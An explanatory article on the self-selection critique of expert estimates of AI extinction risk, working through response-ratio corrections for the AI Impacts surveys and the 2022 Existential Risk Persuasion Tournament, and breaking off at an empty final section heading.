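# The self-selection critique of expert estimates of AI extinction risk

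## What does the self-selection critique claim, and how strong must selection be to matter?

The self-selection critique is an objection to expert estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Most of the criticism concerns two sets of figures. The first comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to authors at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median (middle) answer of about 5% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or "extinction or similar" for short. The second comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as bringing together two kinds of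 forecaster. The median domain expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions) put it at 0.38%.

Critics say that estimates of several percent are too high because people who already worry about the risk are more likely to study it, answer surveys about it and join tournaments on it. Self-selection means that people choose to enter a sample or a profession for reasons that may be linked to the opinion being measured.

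### Where selection can enter

Selection can enter when people choose a career. A graduate student who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million will probably write a thesis on something else. If this filter produces the specialists' high estimates, then most specialists were worried before they read the literature, and equally knowledgeable people who came to the subject for another reason, such as being assigned to it by an employer, should give lower estimates. Better survey methods would not help, because even if every specialist responded, the result would still be high. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander described a survey of people in AI safety and governance whose median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was around 10%. He found this unsurprising because the respondents had devoted their careers to the danger.

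Selection can also occur when people decide whether to answer a survey. If those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the result is non-response bias. Alexander raised this against earlier surveys of AI researchers, where the least speculative-minded might have thought the whole issue stupid and never returned the form. A low response rate produces this bias only if the decision to respond is related to opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two people who didn't answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for different reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Refusals like his push the result upward if the people who refuse hold low estimates. Margaret Mitchell,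 chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who e-mail her asking for more work. Refusals for that reason don't bias the result in any obvious direction, although she suggested that they leave a sample with more junior people and more people keen to have their voices heard.

If non-response bias is inflating the estimates, they should fall as the response rate rises. They should also be higher when the invitation mentions extinction than when it is vague, and lower among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject beforehand. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods distinguishes this bias from question-level non-response, where respondents skip particular questions or drop out midway. Skipping is much easier to detect because it leaves gaps in the data at the questions people disliked, while people who never start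 the survey leave no answers to examine.

A forecasting tournament takes up months of a participant's time, so people choose whether to join and then, each week, whether to stay. Selection at these points would show up as a difference between the early forecasts of those who quit and those who finished, and as an expert group with unusually close ties to circles where concern about AI is common. Organisers also select participants. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) notes a tentative worry about sampling bias in the tournament, because the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, which he was not.

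### Early statements of the objection

The objection is older than any of these figures. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, informally surveyed participants at a conference it hosted on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported their median guesses for the probability of human extinction before 2100: 19% from all causes, 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from molecular nanotech weapons, 1% from nuclear war and 0.05% from a natural pandemic. They told readers to treat the numbers with caution, partly because of who had answered which questions. The calculation excluded blanks, although some might have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion".

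Two years later these medians came up in the comments under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. One commenter objected that the sample consisted of people who thought the risks important enough to attend a conference about them, and that it probably came from the far end of a long tail of opinion. Another replied that most attendees worked on other risks, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and had still given AI more than a quarter of the total risk. The topics listed on the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page fit that description, and include nuclear terrorism, supernovae, comets, pandemics and ecological disasters. But the reply answers only half of the objection, because people who choose to attend such a conference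 may overestimate extinction risk in general without leaning towards AI in particular. It supports AI's share of the total, though only loosely because medians do not add up, but it doesn't support the 19% total itself, and if that is inflated, the 5% for AI probably is too.

A later forum exchange shifted the objection from who attends to who produces estimates. A commenter pointed out that most people never put a figure on human extinction, and that those who do mostly work on the problem, because they care enough to bother. Readers add a second filter when they disregard anyone who has not spent much time on the question, since people who think the risk is small have not. The commenter concluded that published estimates of extinction risk probably run high, but saw no need for a massive adjustment. Another participant replied that they mostly listened to people with a proven ability to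 reason about strange futures, and knew of nobody like that who put the risk below 10%. The commenter responded by comparing the question to tax policy. The commenter had never shown any ability to reason about tax, having judged the long-term future a better use of time. Someone who thought tax overwhelmingly important and listened only to people with a record on it would never hear that judgement.

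Other forum users have made a related complaint, that organisations which raise money to fight a risk have an incentive to overstate it. This differs from self-selection because the incentive would exist even if the staff had been chosen at random.

### How much selection it takes

None of these commenters said how strong the selection would have to be to matter. Suppose a researcher is "concerned" if they hold the view in question, for example that extinction or a similar outcome has at least a 5% chance. The strength of selection is then the response ratio k, which is how many times as likely a concerned researcher is to take part as an unconcerned one.

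Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are concerned and 750 are not. If 30% of the concerned and 10% of the unconcerned reply, k is 3 and each group contributes 75 respondents. Half of the respondents are then concerned, compared with a quarter of the researchers invited.

To run this backwards, let r be the share of respondents who hold the view. Each unconcerned respondent stands for k times as many people as each concerned one does, so the unconcerned share needs a weight of k:

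**true share = r / (r + k(1 − r))**

With r = 0.5 and k = 3, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. Equivalently, dividing the odds among respondents by k gives the odds among everyone invited.

The response rate limits how far the correction can lower the estimate. In the example, 150 of 1,000 people replied, a response rate of 15%, the same as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Seventy-five of those who replied were concerned, so at least 75 of the 1,000 must be, however reluctant the unconcerned were to reply. The true share therefore cannot be lower than r multiplied by the response rate, which is 7.5% here.

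A majority among respondents is a minority in the full population when the true share drops below one half. That happens when r is smaller than k(1 − r), which rearranges to:

**k > r / (1 − r)**

For selection to turn a minority into a 90% majority, k (the response rate of concerned researchers divided by that of unconcerned ones) would have to exceed 9. The threshold is 3 for a 75% majority and 1.5 for a 60% majority. For a 51% majority it is 1.04, a difference in willingness to respond that no survey could rule out. Grace and colleagues reported that 57.8% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The threshold for that majority is 1.37, so it was an artefact of selection if 18 in 100 concerned researchers replied and only 13 in 100 unconcerned ones did.

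Findings about large minorities hold up better under the correction. In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The table applies the correction to both ends of that range and to the 57.8%.

| Response ratio k | 57.8% of respondents becomes | 51% becomes | 38% becomes |
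|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48% | 41% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| 5 | 22% | 17% | 11% |

The figures in all three columns shrink, the first by the most percentage points. The claim that "most researchers think so" depends on the share being above 50%, and 57.8% is close to that threshold, whereas "a good many researchers think so" has no such threshold nearby. For the 38% to fall below one researcher in ten, k would have to exceed 5.5. It could not fall below one in twenty at a 15% response rate, because even if every researcher with that view had replied, they would still make up nearly 6% of those invited.

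Comparisons across a row can mislead because k may not be the same for every view. People who put the risk at 10% or more may be keener to answer than people who put it at 5%, in which case a larger k would apply to the right-hand columns than to the first.

### Means, medians and extreme answers

The mean depends on the size of every answer, so a few very large answers can raise it substantially. The median depends only on how many answers are above and below it. In another invented population of 1,000 researchers, 300 put the risk at 1%, 400 at 5%, 250 at 10% and 50 at 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 8.8%. If three in ten of the 50 most alarmed researchers reply to a survey, and one in ten of the others do, there are 110 respondents, 15 of them alarmed. The mean of their answers is 15.3%, while the median is still 5%.

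A higher response rate among only the people with the most extreme estimates can therefore nearly double the mean without changing the median. Selection across a wider range of estimates can move the median too. If the 250 people at 10% had also been three times as likely to reply as those below them, the median would have doubled to 10%. The 5% median in the real survey is also less secure than medians are sometimes taken to be, because a median of at least 5% means only that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more. On one question, 57.8% did so. If people with estimates of 5% or more were over 1.37 times as likely to reply as those with lower estimates, correcting for that difference would bring the median below 5%, though possibly not far below.

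The 2023 means for extinction or similar ranged from 14% to 19%, well above the medians of 5% or 10%. This gap does not prove selection. In the hypothetical population, the mean was above the median before anyone had decided whether to reply, because estimates can fall much further above 5% than below it.

### A biased sample and a wrong estimate

This arithmetic, including the correction formula, concerns what researchers believe, not how likely extinction is. Suppose that only engineers who distrust a certain dam ask to inspect it, and that nearly all the inspectors expect it to fail. Their answers are worthless as a poll of engineers, but they may still be the best available information about the dam if those engineers distrusted it because they had noticed a crack. The answers are poor information about the dam if the engineers distrust all dams.

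A critic who concludes that the risk is lower because the sample is biased must also assume that whatever drew people in had little to do with evidence. Grace and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they found that their respondents who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were more pessimistic. They wrote that more thought presumably improves a forecast, but that people may also think a lot about a subject because it already worries them.

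An unselected sample doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, since people with no stake in a question may also know little about it. The tournament's experts had chosen to take part, and their short-run forecasts provide one modest check on whether they were poor judges in general. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found domain experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Those questions covered only the first three years, and the experts' accuracy on them had no meaningful relationship with how high their long-run risk forecasts were.

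## Do worried researchers inflate the AI Impacts surveys?

Worried researchers probably inflate the survey results a little, though nobody has measured by how much. The evidence is strongly against the idea that a core of committed worriers produces the 5% median. A milder bias is still possible, and even a fairly mild one would be enough to invalidate the claim that most researchers see at least a 5% risk.

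In October 2023 AI Impacts tried to email everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. It found 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace and colleagues had first run a trial on a tenth of the addresses, offering half the people $50 and the other half nothing. Payment raised the response rate substantially, so they offered $50 to everybody. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it named some of the researchers running the survey, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more about the topic.

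Four questions dealt with extinction. In one, all respondents were told to suppose that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Each respondent also got one of three further questions, chosen at random, about extinction or a similar outcome: the chance that future AI advances cause it (median 5%), the chance that they cause it within 100 years (5%), and the chance that human inability to control AI causes it (10%). Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, and its higher median shows that the answers are rough regardless of who gave them.

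The other editions were very similar. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a 2022 median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, the same as in 2016. The 2024 edition, covered in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, again went to researchers who had published at top AI venues.

### Skipped questions and early exits

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of AI-risk campaigning, charged that only 3% of the people contacted in 2022 had answered the extinction question. That figure is about right. AI Impacts had 738 respondents that year, around 17% of those it contacted, and 149 of them answered the question about AI advances causing extinction or similar. AI Impacts had assigned the question to only a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. A random subset makes a result noisier but doesn't bias it, so the relevant figure for bias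 in 2022 is the 17% who took part, not the 3%. When 1,321 people answered the same question in 2023, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%, compared with 15.7% the year before.

AI Impacts reports that 95% of people who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the final page, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Suppose the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned about extinction, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

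Those figures leave out anyone who, like Thomas Dietterich, read the questions and declined. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small because these people could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third. But in the worst case, where all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% falls from 57.8% of respondents to 49% of everyone who opened the survey, which is no longer a majority. If half of them would have answered that way and the other half had the same spread of views as the respondents, the share is 53%.

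Half of the respondents got questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, which partly answers Dietterich's complaint that the questions were slanted.

### How large a bias is plausible?

Katja Grace, the head of AI Impacts, summarised the survey's results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). In a January 2024 comment on the summary, a user called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. Most of the people who didn't respond never saw a question. Leading medical journals want response rates above 60% or 65%. lilly had also discussed the surveys with a computer science professor, who was sympathetic to worries about AI but did not recognise the reported level of concern among colleagues.

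The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how large the bias could be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly bad outcomes. If people concerned about risk had been three times as likely to answer, he put the true share at 20%; the correction formula gives 18%. But he found a ratio of 3 implausibly large, and said that even 2 would surprise him. His own guess was around 1.5, about the size of the largest demographic differences in response rates, and he said the bias could run in either direction. At a ratio of 1.5, the formula lowers 40% to 31%, or raises it to 50% if unconcerned people were more likely to answer.

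Christiano's main reason was that the invitation described a survey about AI progress, so views on extinction could affect the decision to respond only indirectly. Indirect effects are much weaker than direct ones. Suppose an interest in the future of technology doubles a researcher's chance of responding, and 60% of concerned researchers have this interest, compared with 40% of unconcerned ones. Concerned researchers are then only 1.14 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones. Christiano also mentioned the "piranha problem", the statistical point that a great many factors can't all have large and separate effects on the same outcome. If views on extinction doubled the response rate to a survey about AI progress, dozens of other loosely related opinions should do the same, but they can't all have effects that large.

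This defence works for the 40%, who remain a large minority at any ratio Christiano found believable, but it works poorly for the majority who gave at least 5%, because they stop being a majority at a ratio of 1.37, which is below his own guess. Still, for a single trait that doubles the response rate to produce that ratio, the trait would have to be far more common among concerned researchers than among unconcerned ones, for example 70% against 24%. That is a strong association, but perhaps not an absurd one if the trait is a willingness to spend 15 minutes on speculative questions about AI.

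### Who answered

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. The table lists the groups that were less likely than average to respond.

| Group | Response rate relative to average | How their answers differed | Likely effect of having too few of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Same 5% median as academics | Little or none on the median |
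| Women | 66% | Less extreme, for good and bad outcomes alike | Slightly too many extreme answers |
| Researchers with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | Little difference by seniority | Little |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% | Median of 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe | Estimates slightly too low |

Margaret Mitchell had suggested that samples like this one contain more junior people. Judged by citations, she was right, but this doesn't seem to affect the extinction estimates much. Women were also underrepresented, but they made up only about one in ten of those invited, so restoring them to that share could change any percentage in the results by three or four points at most. The shortage of researchers from Asia lowers the extinction estimates, whereas the critics argue that self-selection raises them.

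AI Impacts had made a similar check on the first edition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had not responded and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. According to the paper, this rules out a large bias from the traits measured, but not from others. Mitchell also suggested that people keen to have their voices heard are more likely to answer, but nobody can look up how keen a person is to be heard.

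Recipients might also have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under several combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). All the logo combinations got response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she was sending small batches and changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Even a careful experiment would need to compare the answers as well as the response rates, because a logo that attracts ten worried researchers and puts off ten sceptics leaves the response rate unchanged.

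The estimates also haven't risen as fewer people responded. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to about 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, the opposite of what the critique predicts. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT came out between those two surveys and AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six.

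### Respondents with little interest in the subject

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more eager than others to take the survey. A handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. Their possible effect can be estimated from the 10.3% of respondents who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option for those with a particular interest in the subject. If all of them were removed, and every one had given an estimate above the median, the new median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original responses. That answer is still 5%, because only 42.2% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. The median would not drop below 5% until the most worried 15.6% of respondents were removed.

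AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). Their median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because of it, so critics who attribute the 5% to worried researchers have no obvious explanation for this result.

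Sceptics could still be missing from the low-interest group. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly will usually have given it little thought, and if such researchers are less likely to respond, their absence raises this group's median too. Another difficulty is that the respondents least likely to have selected themselves are also the least informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with them. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's forum post, suspected that many people enter 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". AI Impacts replies to this kind of worry that someone with a minuscule probability in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That seems right, but a respondent with no definite probability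 in mind could easily settle on 5%.

### Asking the people who did not answer

The direct way to measure non-response bias is to get answers from people who ignored the survey. Müller and Bostrom tried this for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), after polling several groups that included highly cited AI authors and participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They sent personal appeals to 28 people who had not responded, and three replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the conference, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased. His refusal shows that the sceptics lilly had in mind exist, but three replies are far too few to show how common they are.

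In 2024 AI Impacts included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. One expected advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other expected attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away for reasons related to their opinions.

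Suppose that 10% of non-respondents are principled refusers who all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Non-respondents were 85% of those contacted in 2023, so the refusers would be 8.5% of the total. The share giving a chance of at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to 53%, which corresponds to a response ratio of about 1.2. To end the majority, principled refusers would have to be about 16% of non-respondents, or nearly one in six. Twelve volunteers aren't enough to establish a rate, although two out of twelve is also one in six.

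Higher payments might bring in some of the people who don't respond. lilly proposed approaching about 4,000 researchers and offering each perhaps $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts still says that one way it could estimate the bias is to pay some people much more than $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's.

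### Other surveys

People who choose to attend an event can give very different answers from the surveyed researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to the different population, the altered wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress. Whatever each factor contributed, the AI Impacts respondents do not look like an audience drawn by the subject.

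*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower median probability of extremely bad outcomes, 2%, from a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences. The response rate was 20%, and respondents, like those of AI Impacts, were more often academics and less often highly cited than non-respondents. Because the response rates and respondents were so similar, self-selection is not an obvious explanation for the difference between 2% and 5%. The wording of the questions was not identical, and estimates of such small probabilities may simply be unstable.

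Critics can also point to a survey by a University College London team, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their one main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the survey as covering over 4,000 researchers. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, which leaves even more room for non-response bias than the 15% rate of AI Impacts' own survey. But the two surveys' results don't conflict, because the London question measured researchers' priorities, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misinformation because it is already doing harm. Since each researcher could name only one worry, a danger that all of them ranked second would score zero.

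When respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey rated eleven AI-related scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share calling for extreme concern. The same pool of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for extinction or a similar outcome.

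## Does self-selection explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament?

Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, but the published figures are consistent with anything from a small part to most of it. The organisers recruited experts in a way that favoured people who already cared about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). But some sceptical superforecasters refused to take part, and much of the gap seems to come from disagreement about how much AI will transform the economy.

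### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's summary of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, swaps these two numbers, but it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 of them. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, and 9 in climate.

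Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams with others from their own group. The organisers next combined the two groups in mixed teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

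To find experts, the institute contacted university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and independent analysts assessed their expertise from their publications and work history. One call for participants, on the Effective Altruism Forum, was for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three to four months. The pay was between $2,000 and $10,000. Unlike the AI Impacts invitation, this call named existential risk as the subject, so people's opinion of the risk could directly affect whether they applied.

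Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, it used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, the research proposal behind the tournament, had put forward this method. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were, the higher the participant's score. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 40% could still score well by correctly predicting that most others would put it far lower.

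The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports. Catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Unlike the AI Impacts wording, neither definition covers permanent disempowerment without mass death.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
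| All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

### The effective altruism objection

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its report that the experts came heavily from this community. About 42% of them said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The report also found that 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the large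 number of effective altruists among the experts had probably shifted the group's estimates.

The two meetup figures show that the groups differ in make-up, but not how much this affects the estimates. The institute splits its headline medians by expertise rather than meetup attendance, and the 42% covers all 80 experts, including those outside AI.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference in meetup attendance could matter. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk range from about 0.1% to near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup, and that all of them gave higher estimates than every expert who had not. If only 9% had attended, as among superforecasters, the median would have been roughly 0.7%, the estimate now at about the 32nd percentile, and most of the gap would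 disappear. If two-thirds of the attendees were above the median, the same adjustment would lower it to about 1.5%, still four times the superforecasters' figure. If attendees and non-attendees gave similar estimates, the median would stay at 3%.

Even a large difference between attendees and non-attendees would not prove self-selection, because some people go to meetups after reading about the risk and becoming worried.

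### Experts who quit

Another commenter on the institute's announcement thought taking part was a stranger choice for experts than for superforecasters, who already saw themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments. Fifty-one percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments that AI could cause extinction this century.

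The follow-up survey after the tournament provides some evidence against the last step of this argument. Hadshar reports the tournament forecasts of those who answered it, and their median estimates of AI extinction were lower than those of their groups as a whole. The median was 2% for the 21 AI experts who answered, compared with 3% for all 29. For the 78 superforecasters who answered, it was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. The samples are small, and the people who answered the follow-up are not quite the same as those who finished the tournament, but there is no sign here that dropout raised the experts' median.

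### Comparing experts in different fields

If effective altruism were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be much smaller for risks that the movement considers minor, such as nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. It is also more than five times Ord's, even though his also counts outcomes short of extinction. So a gap of this size does not seem to require effective altruism.

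This comparison does not rule out a more general kind of self-selection. People may go into nuclear policy because they fear nuclear war, just as others may study AI risk because they fear AI. The institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general sense that civilisation is fragile could both draw people to these fields and raise their estimates.

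But the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Past asteroid impacts provide a rough base rate, while AI has no similar record, so temperament has less room to affect the asteroid estimate.

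The 15 specialists in long-run risks are the group most likely to have chosen their subject out of concern. They disagreed less among themselves about extinction from AI than the AI experts did, but that could result from shared knowledge as easily as from a shared reason for entering the field.

### The experts who best predicted other people's answers

The five AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts and below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters with higher scores also tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well on reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions. If that held for long-range questions, it would support critics who think the typical expert's estimate is too high.

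Five people is a very small sample, though, and their scores could have a more mundane explanation. People often guess what others think by starting from their own opinion, so an expert who already agreed with the superforecasters would predict their answers more easily and score well without being a better judge of AI. Hadshar reports that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. This advantage may come from familiarity, since superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

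### Anchoring and the wording of the question

The experts may also have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The forum commenter who raised the meetup figures suggested that anchoring had pulled the experts towards 5% and that superforecasters were better at resisting it.

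But both groups received the same list, so anchoring creates a gap only if experts are more susceptible to it. Anchoring can also pull estimates down. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and did not want to go above it.

A separate survey of 912 college graduates shows how unstable such estimates can be. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. The institute then showed members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The graduates' first estimate for AI was close to the experts', although they had not been recruited for their interest in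 the risk. This would be stronger evidence against the self-selection critique if their estimate had not changed so much when the question was asked differently.

That is a 750,000-fold drop for extinction from any cause. The second version changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from using odds and how much from seeing very small numbers. The experiment does show that the public's percentages are weak evidence for the experts' percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody tested this on either group. Superforecasters answered in the same format as the experts, so even if the format inflated the experts' 3%, it would explain the gap only if it affected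 superforecasters less.

### What the two groups believed about AI

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, when a generalist could easily have missed how fast language models were improving. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Another participant, however, complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

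The follow-up survey helps show how much of the gap comes from different expectations about AI. Among those who answered it, the AI experts' extinction estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. The institute asked both groups to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transforms the world as deeply, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. When the institute asked them to suppose instead that in some year by 2070 the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year, the medians were 3% and 1%. Under this second assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 5% and 3%.

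The gap shrinks from ninefold to threefold when both groups assume explosive growth, and to less than twofold when the forecast period is also extended by a century. AI experts gave such growth a 25% chance by 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. This disagreement seems to be the best-supported rival explanation for the gap, though it doesn't exclude self-selection. People who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to go into AI, so experts may have been selected partly for that expectation.

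Participants also complained about low effort. One said that teammates' notes often seemed hastily written and that the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another recalled that only about one in three people in their group joined the discussion, and a third participant saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Lack of effort could explain why so few people changed their minds, but it doesn't explain why the experts were more worried from the start. More effort might not have brought the two sides closer, since a later and more intensive Forecasting Research Institute project also left sceptics and concerned forecasters far apart.

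### Were the superforecasters selected too?

The organisers approached many superforecasters personally. Karger said that three declined because they didn't think the risks were serious, thought the experts were wrong, and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. Refusals like these leave the superforecasters' median too high. Three more very low estimates would hardly move the median of a group of 88, but others may have stayed away for the same reason without telling anyone.

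Karger also suggested that some of the most worried experts had been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' median too low. If both effects were real, the tournament understated the gap between the two groups. He was less concerned about the missing experts because the tournament's results were close to those of earlier expert surveys. This similarity is not very reassuring, because the earlier work he found included a survey of people at a conference, who had also chosen to be there.

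Self-selection can raise or lower the experts' average estimate. The call for participants probably attracted people who took the risk seriously, but the time commitment may have put off some of the most worried experts. The institute did not claim that the people who signed up were representative of experts in their fields.

### Accuracy since 2022

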